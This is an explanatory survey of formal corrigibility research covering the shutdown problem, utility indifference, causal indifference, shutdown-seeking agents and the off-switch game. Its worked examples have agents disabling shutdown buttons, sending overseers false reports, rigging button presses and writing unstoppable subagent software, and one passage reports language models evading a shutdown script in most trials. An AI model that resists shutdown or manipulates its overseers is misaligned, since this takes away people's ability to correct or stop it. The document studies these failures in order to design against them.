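# Corrigibility as a formal property: small decision models of deference and shutdown

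## What corrigibility asks for, and how a small model can state it

Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting outside correction, including shutdown and changes of goal, without manipulating the people doing the correcting. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They considered an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whose makers discover that they gave it the wrong goal. A programmer can stop ordinary software and rewrite it, but a capable enough agent might notice what she is about to do and interfere. The usual theory of rational choice gives the agent a reason to do so.

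The paper sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. The overseer, in what follows, is the human who may stop or correct it.

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the overseer's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive her.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells her about the breakage.
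4. It preserves her ability to correct or shut down the system as the system modifies itself or builds new parts, so any new agent that it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent that runs a warehouse overnight and stops whenever someone presses its button meets only part of the list. It might still send cheerful reports so that nobody feels the need to press the button, carry on sorting when it detects that the button's cable has come loose, or write control software that keeps the forklifts driving after the agent has stopped. Soares and colleagues considered these requirements important enough that a failure to produce corrigible agents would be sufficient reason to give up on a project.

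Most of the formal work covers one kind of correction, shutdown. Shutdown is crude, but it makes other kinds of correction easier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that people can alter an agent while it is off, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist later correction. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when asked and tries neither to prevent the request nor to cause it.

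One clause of that short statement, the ban on causing the request, is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe arguably ought to encourage someone to stop it. The argument for keeping the ban is that an agent that gains from being shut down might do harm on purpose to get the button pressed.

### The default reason to resist

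A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The warehouse agent gets a payoff of 10 if it sorts the stock by morning and 0 otherwise. The overseer will press the button during the night with probability 0.4. Disabling the button first takes the agent a little time, which reduces its payoff by 1.

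- Leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Disable the button: 1 × (10 − 1) = 9

So it disables the button, and it would do so whenever the utility lost by disabling it was below 4. The agent does this even though nobody programmed it to fear death. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent that maximises one utility function will also rate a switch to another one poorly, because it judges the switch by its current function. This holds even if it fully understands that its makers intended the other one.

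The same arithmetic applies to anyone who reasons by expected value. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 results, illustrates this with casino gambles. A coin flip between $100 and $10 is worth $55 on average. If the player can cut the top prize to $90 in exchange for a three-in-four chance of winning it, the gamble is worth $70, so the player should take the trade. An expected-value reasoner will give up some value in the better outcome to make it more likely, when the trade raises the average. For the warehouse agent, the better outcome is the one where nobody presses the button.

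Soares and colleagues claim that this result holds for almost any utility function. Thorstad objects that the argument considers only one goal at a time. Staying switched on helps an agent sort stock, but the agent may also have the goal of respecting human preferences. Whether survival serves its goals as a whole depends on what they are and how they are weighted. Thorstad is right about the logic. The calculation above gave the agent 0 for being shut down and no value for respecting the overseer's wishes, and its result depended on those two choices. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, accepts that an agent unsure of its true objective can have a positive incentive to keep its off-switch.

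Some evidence from language models fits this conditional reading, although language models are not textbook maximisers. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models work through maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. By Thorstad's account, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 evaded the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad also stresses that this was a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, so it is weak evidence about what a model would do if continuing meant disaster.

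### The parts of a finite decision model

The two-line calculation is a small decision model. A finite decision model has a list of possible actions, a list of things the agent may observe, a probability for each observation given what the agent has done, a utility for each complete course of events, and an order of moves. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each observation. Because the lists are finite, we can compute the best policy given enough time.

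Suppose the warehouse agent also chooses whether to continue or stop after seeing whether the button was pressed. Its designers have added a penalty of 12 for continuing after a press, which reduces the payoff for sorted stock from 10 to −2 in that case.

| First action | What happens next | Utility if it continues | Utility if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | No press (0.6) | 10 | 0 |
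| Leave the button | Press (0.4) | −2 | 0 |
| Disable the button | No press possible | 9 | −1 |

The way to solve such a tree is to start at the end. With the button left alone and no press, continuing is best and yields 10. After a press, stopping is best and yields 0, so the penalty has worked. With the button disabled, continuing yields 9. Put those three values in place of the final choices and only the opening move remains: leaving the button is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and disabling it is worth 9. In general, for a first action a, an observation o and a last action b, the value of a is

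V(a) = Σₒ p(o; a) · max_b U(a, o, b)

where p(o; a) is the probability of observing o after doing a, and U is the utility of the whole course of events.

The agent therefore disables its button, as it did before the designers added the penalty. The penalty for ignoring a press would make the agent stop if someone pressed the button, but it doesn't make a press any less bad for the agent, which still loses less utility by preventing one.

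Solving a decision tree backwards assumes that the agent correctly predicts its own later choices and plans around them. Thorstad notes that Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proved theorems about shutdown, lists this assumption as a premise, and that some decision theorists reject it as a principle of choice over time. Thorstad does not pursue this objection himself.

For a single agent, a policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. When the overseer also makes choices, many models give both players the same payoff, because the agent is meant to serve her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the framework from which the off-switch game developed, defines optimality for pairs of policies, one for each player. The optimal pair is the one with the highest value among all possible pairs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani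 and colleagues, 2024) uses the same standard.

Optimality requires more than each player responding well to the other. Suppose stop signals can travel by radio or by cable, and agent and overseer must each pick a channel. If both pick radio the shared payoff is 10, if both pick cable it is 6, and if they differ it is 0. Both picking cable is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone, but it is not optimal. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) states that in shared-payoff problems generally, the best pair is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not be the best pair. A theorem about optimal pairs therefore assumes that the players have already coordinated on the best pair, which in practice someone has to arrange.

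### Behaviour, incentive, and the pair

If the overseer in the warehouse example presses the button with probability 0.05 instead of 0.4, and nothing else changes, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. Disabling it still has a value of 9, so the agent leaves the button alone and stops if someone presses it. The question is whether this behavior makes the agent corrigible.

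Judged by its policy, the agent meets the shutdown requirements of corrigibility, because it does not touch the button and it shuts down when the button is pressed. Carey and Everitt emphasise that a tester can check claims about policy without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises anything.

The warehouse agent's incentives look worse. An incentive is the gain in expected utility that an agent gets from one option over the best alternative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer to the human this way. The warehouse agent's incentive to leave the button alone is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, which is positive only because disabling the button carries a large utility penalty. If the agent had another way to disable it with a penalty of only 0.2, disabling would be worth 9.8, the incentive would drop to −0.3, and the agent would disable the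 button.

The five formal desiderata in Soares and colleagues' paper are constraints on what the utility function must and must not give the agent reason to do. They distrust designs that leave the agent's motive to misbehave in place and block only particular ways of acting on it, since an agent penalised for deception will look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The distinction between changing the motive and blocking the behaviour is still central to the field a decade later. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims for a corrigible reward function, and contrasts this with earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong that aimed for a corrigible policy.

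An agent that stops at every request does little good if its overseer is asleep or knows too little to see that she should ask. Some claims are therefore about how the agent and the overseer behave together. One example is shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt's variant of corrigibility. They say explicitly that an agent has it only relative to a particular human and interaction, so the same agent can have it with one overseer but not another. The claims about optimal pairs in shared-payoff games are also of this kind, because they fix the overseer's policy along with the agent's.

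These differences matter when two papers appear to contradict each other. A proof that an agent will obey in some model is compatible with a proof that its utility function gives it reason to prevent the order, as with the warehouse agent when the penalty for disabling was high. Neither proof shows whether the overseer will give the right order.

### Why anyone bothers with toy models

Soares and colleagues study a shutdown button because it is simple enough to reason about exactly, and they say twice that they do not expect to fit literal buttons to real agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse when both betray than when neither does. Few real situations match that puzzle fully, but people have used it to think about many of them. Carey and Everitt treat a one-step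 interaction as a snapshot of a longer one, taken at any moment when the system could shut down.

Every premise in a small model is explicit, so a critic can delete one and see whether the theorem still holds. Much of this literature has grown that way. But a small model also leaves a lot out. In the warehouse tree, "stop" is one branch with a number at the end. Soares and colleagues ask what stopping would mean for an agent that is halfway through putting up a building. It could halt the heavy machinery at once and perhaps endanger people nearby, or keep parts of itself running for days to take the structure down. A finite tree can't settle this, so the modeller has to decide beforehand what to write on the branch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their core insight should carry over to settings with many humans, many machines and physical coercion, but they present this as a belief and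 have no theorem for it.

Whether the warehouse agent disabled its button depended on inputs to the model: how often the overseer pressed the button, the penalty for disabling it, which actions were available, and the value the designers assigned to being switched off. So when a paper claims to show that an agent will or will not let itself be switched off, it helps to check what the argument assumes.

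## The three-step shutdown model and utility indifference

The penalty in the warehouse example made the agent stop after a press, but the agent still had a reason to prevent the press. Soares and colleagues used a three-step model to look for a utility function without that flaw. The agent first takes an action a₁ from a finite list. The overseer then presses the shutdown button or leaves it alone, and the agent learns which from one observation o. Finally, the agent takes a second action a₂, which can be shutting down.

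The designers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want from the agent. They don't fully trust it, which is why they want a button. The shutdown one, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. They have to combine the two into a single function U, and Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for it:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if the overseer presses the button.
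2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

### Choosing the payoff for shutdown

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns a constant c to shutting down after a press and any lower value to carrying on. The agent will then shut down once the button has been pressed. But c also determines how a press compares with no press, and the agent makes that comparison before the overseer decides whether to press.

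Give the warehouse agent three opening moves:

| Opening move | U_N if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Soothe the overseer with false reports | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Alarm the overseer on purpose | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent prefers false reports to honest work when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, or c < 7.75. It prefers raising the alarm to honest work when c > 10.25. Between those two values, it does honest work.

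That looks like a comfortable margin, but it depends on the cost of manipulation. Write v for the value of the default action when nobody presses, q for the chance that nobody presses after it, χ for the cost of manipulating, and δ for the amount by which manipulation shifts the chance of a press. The safe values of c then run

from v − χ − qχ/δ to v − χ + qχ/δ

With v = 10, q = 0.5, χ = 1 and δ = 0.4, this gives the 7.75 and 10.25 above. If χ, the utility the agent loses by manipulating people, falls to 0.1, the interval runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and at 0.01 it runs from 9.9775 to 10.0025. Theorems 1 and 2 in Soares and colleagues' paper establish that both limits exist, since a low enough c makes the agent give up utility to prevent a press and a high enough c makes it give up utility to cause one. A more capable agent can presumably mislead people while losing less utility, so the designers'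 margin for error in choosing c shrinks as the agent improves.

An action can take a little effort and make a press less likely without being manipulative. For example, an agent might work to make its subagents stoppable, and the overseer might relax when she sees this. The theorems only require that one manipulative action with these two properties be available.

The designers could set c to exactly 10, the most U_N that the agent can get without a press. That works in this example, but in general they would have to know in advance how well the agent can do. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that they can't foresee the best policy available to the agent. The right value of c can also change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects far more from carrying on,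 so it has a reason to protect itself from the button.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the same problem with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and the player hasn't seen the coin. A red box holds $50. The player gets the red box if anybody presses a button in the next five minutes, and the blue box otherwise. Before seeing the coin, the player has no reason to care about the button. After seeing tails, the player wants somebody to press it, and after seeing heads, the player wants to stop anyone from pressing it.

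### Paying the agent the difference

The idea of a payoff that adjusts itself goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the detonation.

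Soares and colleagues' version of utility indifference keeps U = U_N when there is no press and sets U = U_S + f(a₁) when there is one, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent does a₁ and nobody presses. This term of f is a bonus that makes up for what the agent loses through a press, and the subtracted term is a penalty that removes what the agent would have gained from shutting down.

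Suppose shutting down is worth 2 under U_S. For honest work, f = 10 − 2 = 8, so a press yields 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. For either kind of manipulation, f = 9 − 2 = 7, so a press yields 2 + 7 = 9, again the same as no press. Honest work is therefore worth 10 and manipulation 9, however likely a press is.

The averages in the definition of f depend on what the agent will do at the last step. U contains f, but f doesn't affect that choice, so the definition isn't circular. By the last step the agent has already taken a₁, so f(a₁) is a fixed number, and adding it to every remaining option doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses exactly as a U_S-maximiser would and shuts down (Theorem 3).

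By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers the first action with the higher expected U_N given no press. If nobody presses, the agent gets that expectation by definition. If somebody does press, f cancels the average of U_S and adds the same expectation. Both branches are worth the same amount, so the chance of a press doesn't affect an action's expected utility, and the agent won't give up any U_N to change that chance. Theorem 5 follows. The agent picks its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press, and if nobody does press, it goes on maximising U_N.

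So far this is what the designers wanted, but Theorem 6 shows a problem. Suppose the warehouse agent can write new control software for its forklifts. A careful version stops the forklifts after the shutdown button is pressed. It takes a little more time, so it is worth 9.9 if nobody presses the button, and U_S is 0 for the resulting shutdown. A quick version is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, but after a press its forklifts keep driving when the agent has stopped, and U_S is −1,000 for that outcome.

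- Careful software: f = 9.9 − 0 = 9.9, so a press yields 0 + 9.9 = 9.9
- Quick software: f = 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press yields −1,000 + 1,010 = 10

The agent writes the quick version, however small the saving and however terrible the shutdown, because f fully compensates it for the damage. The *Pedagogical Guide* illustrates this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin flip decides which box the player gets. The casino promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one, so the player puts everything in the red box. Shutdown is like the blue box, so the agent has no incentive to prepare to land the drones gently or halt the forklifts, even if the designers write those goals into U_S.

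This completely fails the fourth desideratum, and patching the formula won't help much, because the fifth desideratum conflicts with the fourth. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button will also refuse to spend resources on stoppable forklifts, as any U_N-maximiser would. If the designers want it to spend resources on them, they have to specify how much. The amount shouldn't be unlimited either, since Soares and colleagues expect that such an agent would waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

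Carey and Everitt worked out conditions under which utility indifference would still be safe. The agent's first action, chosen on the assumption that no request will come, must leave the agent able to stop and the overseer informed enough to ask when she should. Both instructions must always have some chance of arriving, and stopping must never do expected harm. Even then, the only guarantee is that the agent obeys the requests that actually come. The quick forklift software violates the first condition because it leaves the agent unable to stop, and nothing in the design steers the agent away from that software.

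### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 implies that the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, but this doesn't settle the second and third desiderata, because an agent can also change *when* a press happens.

Soares and colleagues' example has a coin. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Since the agent ranks its first actions by expected U_N given no press, the two options compare as follows:

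- Watch: without a press, heads and tails remain equally likely, so 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Build the arm: without a press, the coin must have landed heads, so 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but tails now always leads to a press. After a press, the agent receives the payoff it would have expected without one, which is 10, so it gets the winning payoff whichever way the coin lands.

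Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news", which means choosing an action because learning that one had done it would be good news, even though the action does nothing to bring about the good outcome. Conversely, if somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

The example with a robot arm and a coin is fairly harmless. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button is more worrying, because it could commit to doing something destructive whenever its plans go badly, so that the overseer shuts it down in just those cases. If people tend to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it also has a reason to change those people.

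### Reasoning from causes

The arm benefits the agent because the agent conditions on there being no press, estimating what the world is probably like given that nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues suggested using a counterfactual instead and left the details to later work. In the causal version, the agent considers what would happen if an outside intervention kept the button from being pressed and left everything before that unchanged. Causal notation marks this intervention with "do", so E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] is the average of U_N under that intervention.

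Fixing the weights on the two utility functions isn't enough by itself. Arbital considers an agent that always gives a weight of 0.75 to the expected value of U_N given no press, and 0.25 to the expected value of U_S given a press, whatever the real odds of a press. An asteroid will hit Earth with probability 0.99. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The U_N term is then very high, as in the smaller example of the coin and the arm, because it only counts cases where the asteroid misses.

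Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, gave the causal version a concrete mechanism. Somebody rolls an imaginary three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε it lands on side a, and an invisible mechanism keeps the button from going down. With the same probability it lands on side b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility counts U_N only when the die shows a, and U_S only when the die shows b. In effect it maximises

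w · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − w) · E[U_S | do(press)]

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. In the only cases that count, pushing or guarding the button does nothing, so the agent has no reason to do either.

In the coin example, with the button held up, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent builds an arm. Both options score 5 under U_N, so any effort spent on the arm is wasted. In the forklift example, with w at one half, the careful software scores 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.95, and the quick software scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. The agent now prepares for shutdown because no bonus offsets the damage. Carey and Everitt's conditions for causal indifference are therefore weaker. They require only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent has a reason to look for it.

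The designers still have to decide how heavily U_S penalizes a bad shutdown. If it scored the runaway forklifts at −0.05 instead of −1,000, the quick software would again score higher, at 4.975 against 4.95. Causal indifference, unlike utility indifference, lets the designers specify how much staying stoppable is worth, but they have to set that value correctly.

Taylor then showed two ways her own construction fails, the first of which involves bets. The agent cares only about cases in which an invisible mechanism sets the button, so it plans as if the button's position were independent of whether the overseer pushes it. Suppose the overseer pushes the button half the time and it always works. The agent can take a bet that gives it 3 units of U_N if the overseer pushes the button and it stays up, and takes away 1 unit otherwise. Considering only the case where the mechanism holds the button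 up, the agent calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts. In reality, the button never stays up when pushed, so the agent loses 1 unit every time.

The other failure is worse. Suppose, as in Taylor's example, that the people in charge would use bombs if the button failed. In the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, some people have pushed it, seen nothing happen, and turned to bombs, which is bad for U_N. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure beforehand that people won't resist after a failed press, for example by manipulating them psychologically. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. She attributes both failures to the agent ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to the people around it.

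*Stop button towards a causal solution* later proposes intervening on whether the humans want to shut the agent down, rather than on the button. This should deal with the bombs, since people who don't want to shut the agent down won't use bombs to do it. But the agent still plans for worlds in which people's wishes are disconnected from their usual causes, so it should still find odd bets about those wishes attractive.

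Other gaps are unrelated to betting. Until the overseer decides, the agent has a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions, because it will soon learn which utility function it has to maximize. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* wanted an agent that notices the signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage without trying to influence the button. Causal indifference doesn't allow this, because its weights stay the same whatever the signs.

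The agent may still manipulate people for reasons unconnected with the button. In an example from Carey and Everitt, manipulating the overseer at the start raises the agent's normal reward if no shutdown request comes, but it also means that she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants. Agents built on utility indifference and on causal indifference both manipulate her. They gain nothing from her failure to ask, but they have no reason to avoid it either. Her expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the agent had shut down.

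### What indifference costs

The post that attracted the comment about warning signs, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, is an earlier proposal by Taylor and Chris Olah. Their agent holds the chance of a press fixed while it compares its options, and the fixed value has to match the chance that its own behaviour really produces. They tried it on a game with four actions:

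| Action | Utility if no press | Utility if press | What really happens | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | No press | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Press | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Press | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | No press | 9 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, and given no press it would rather have made ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, and given a press it would rather have shut down. The only stable policy is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. The chance of a press is then one half, so both actions appear to be worth 5, while destroying the button appears to be worth only 4.5.

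So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but the last column shows that it actually gets 0 every time by its own utility function. It either shuts down without being asked, or makes paperclips and gets nothing for them because the button was pressed. Because it ignored its influence on the button, it chose the two worst actions on the list.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable because two conditions conflict. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event, such as a button press, that the agent should not care about. "Sane pure bets" requires that when the event is equally likely under two actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. "Weak indifference" requires that the agent prefer one action to another when it is better both if the event happens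 and if it doesn't. An agent that broke weak indifference would be accepting a worse result in both cases to change the chance of the event.

The two conditions can't both hold, although each looks like common sense. In one example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will probably persuade the king of the country he visits to surrender, so that country has only a 0.1 chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against the country he visits.

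| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the courier is going to Northland with a bet on Northland. By sane pure bets, the agent switches to a bet on Southland, because this raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing the odds of the war. By weak indifference, it then sends the courier to Southland with the same bet, because that saves 0.1 whoever wins. By sane pure bets, it now prefers to bet on Northland. By weak indifference, it prefers to send that bet to Northland, which is where it started, so its preferences are circular. The same construction works for any utility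 function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

Replacing weak indifference with a milder condition doesn't help, because the milder condition and sane pure bets together imply weak indifference. The milder condition requires an agent to be indifferent only between actions that have equal value given the event and equal value given its absence. Suppose action A has a higher value than B in both cases, and let C be an action with A's values and B's chance of the event. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets and is indifferent between A and C by the milder condition. It therefore prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

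Utility indifference satisfies weak indifference but not good betting. Soares and colleagues' agent would accept a sealed bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It would accept even if a press were nearly certain, because f compensates it for the lost million. An ordinary maximiser with a fixed payoff c bets well but, as in the war example, accepts a loss to shift the odds.

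The proof shows that no design can meet both conditions in every possible situation. It does not rule out a design that breaks one of them in limited and harmless ways, and the proof's author recommends looking for such a design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves related theorems from other innocuous-looking conditions.

Readers of the proof also objected to the conditions themselves. One imagined an AI tasked with raising human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people smarter but also makes them never want to shut the AI down. Both options reduce the chance that anyone presses the shutdown button to about zero, and the virus gets results sooner, so the sane pure bets condition requires the AI to release the virus. If that is right, a corrigible agent *should* violate the condition, at least where its action works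 by changing what people want. Another reader objected to indifference, arguing that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. Someone replied that such an agent would have an interest in what its users want, and could serve that interest by misleading them about how helpful it is. That reply seems right to me, and seems to apply to objections of this kind generally, because any preference that depends on a person's wishes also gives the agent a reason to influence those wishes.

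### Agents whose goal is to shut down

All of these designs try to keep the agent from caring about the button. The opposite approach is to make it want to shut down. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal, which it pursues if it fails to shut down. In another version, shutdown is the only goal, and the developers promise to switch the AI off once it has done a reasonable job. Conitzer credits *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, with discussing the same idea, including using the button as a reward for finished tasks and designs in which dangerous capabilities would lead the AI to the button.

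This deliberately gives up the third desideratum. In the warehouse example, it amounts to setting c to 100, far above the limit of 10.25. Alarming the overseer is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.9, while honest work is worth only 55, so Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent might do harm to get the shutdown button pressed applies in full.

Conitzer's answer is to give the agent an easier way to reach shutdown. He would put it inside two nested sandboxes, or barriers between the agent and the rest of the world. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. Any capability that would worry the developers should also let the agent open the inner sandbox. If they fear that it will get unrestricted access to the internet, they set up a website that shuts it down after a single visit, and tell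 it the address. If they fear that it will manipulate people, they give it puzzles about other minds that are easier than manipulating anyone, and solving them opens the inner sandbox.

In the warehouse example, solving a puzzle that leads directly to the button is worth 100 and alarming the overseer is worth 90.9, so an agent that can solve the puzzle has no reason to alarm her. An agent that can alarm her but can't solve the puzzle will still alarm her. In Conitzer's terms, this means the developers have made the inner sandbox too strong.

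The reason to accept an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown is that, in the intended case, an AI capable enough to reach the button switches itself off and does no harm, while a weaker one settles for the useful work. Conitzer also thinks that deferring to humans demands a lot of them, because they must judge correctly when to shut a system down and then do it even while they profit from the system. An automatic tripwire avoids relying on them at the moment of danger, and unlike with ordinary tripwires, the AI tries to set it off.

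He offers an informal theorem. Describe each AI by a capabilities vector, a list of scores for what it can do. Let the scores be for hacking and persuasion, and suppose that an AI at (8, 4) would be dangerous. The theorem assumes that for every dangerous vector like this one:

- (a) some vector lower on every score, say (5, 2), is enough to break out of the inner sandbox, as is everything above it;
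- (b) the developers will at some point test an AI in between, say (6, 3), and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- (c) that AI will break out and press the button immediately;
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

So nobody ever creates the AI at (8, 4). They would have tested the AI at (6, 3) first and stopped when it pressed the button.

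The proof is trivial, and Conitzer says the assumptions are strong and that he wrote them down to expose the difficulties. Assumption (a) requires the developers to anticipate every dangerous capability. A jump from (4, 2) to (8, 4) breaks (b). Assumption (c) contains most of the original alignment problem. An AI might delay while it rearranges the world to make its shutdown more certain, or build other AIs to check that it really is off. If training has taught it to finish every task it receives, it might complete the secondary goal before shutting down. It might also help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that they would then do the same for it. Conitzer would specify a quick and graceful shutdown, but specifying "graceful" raises the same problems as specifying U_S.

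He also can't prove the weaker claim that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures never hurts. An AI that escaped by accident might turn out to be good for us, and the goal would have prevented that. People could also come to depend on an AI that runs essential services for years before it solves its puzzle and switches itself off. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

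Assumption (d) concerns people, and I expect it to fail first in practice. After a shutdown, the easiest way to get the product working again is to strengthen the inner sandbox a little. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers keep strengthening it until the AI can do dangerous things and still can't reach its button.

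## The off-switch game: deferring because the overseer knows something

An agent built on utility indifference has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but it also has no reason to preserve it, because it learns nothing from a press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent that would have a reason to preserve the button. Their agent tries to maximise the overseer's utility without knowing exactly what it is, and treats her decision whether to press the button as evidence about it. If she presses it, the agent's planned action was probably bad for her, so the agent does better by not taking it.

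### The game

The agent has one action in mind. Suppose the warehouse agent has found some pallets of food that look spoiled, and could send them to landfill tonight. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the overseer a chance to intervene (disabling the off switch is one way of doing this);
- wait, which means telling her what it proposes and letting her either allow it or switch the agent off;
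- switch itself off.

U is the value of the action to the overseer, and being off is worth 0. She knows U, but she can't write her utility function down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over U. Agent and overseer get the same payoff:

| Agent's move | If the overseer would press | If the overseer would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

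Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. When Δ is negative, the agent doesn't wait. It bypasses the overseer if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if E[U] is negative.

All of this depends on the link between π and U. Suppose the switch were pressed at random, leaving the agent running with probability q regardless of U. Waiting would then be worth q · E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it could never beat the better alternative. Uncertainty about U would also make no difference. An agent that can't learn more about its utility function behaves the same if its designers replace the distribution with its average, which is why much of AI research ignores this kind of uncertainty. The agent can learn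 more when a person controls the off switch.

The game also assumes that the overseer has all the facts she needs. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and find that even an agent helping a perfectly rational overseer sometimes avoids shutdown.

### Why waiting pays

A rational overseer allows the action if U ≥ 0 and presses otherwise. Waiting then yields max{U, 0}, which is the full value of a good action and 0 in place of a bad one. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, and neither is ever larger than max{U, 0}. So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, which is the first half of Theorem 1. Subtraction gives the size of the incentive:

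- Compared with acting, waiting avoids an expected harm of P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0].
- Compared with switching off, waiting secures an expected benefit of P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0].

Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. It is strictly positive whenever the agent thinks the action might help and might also hurt, which is the second half of the theorem.

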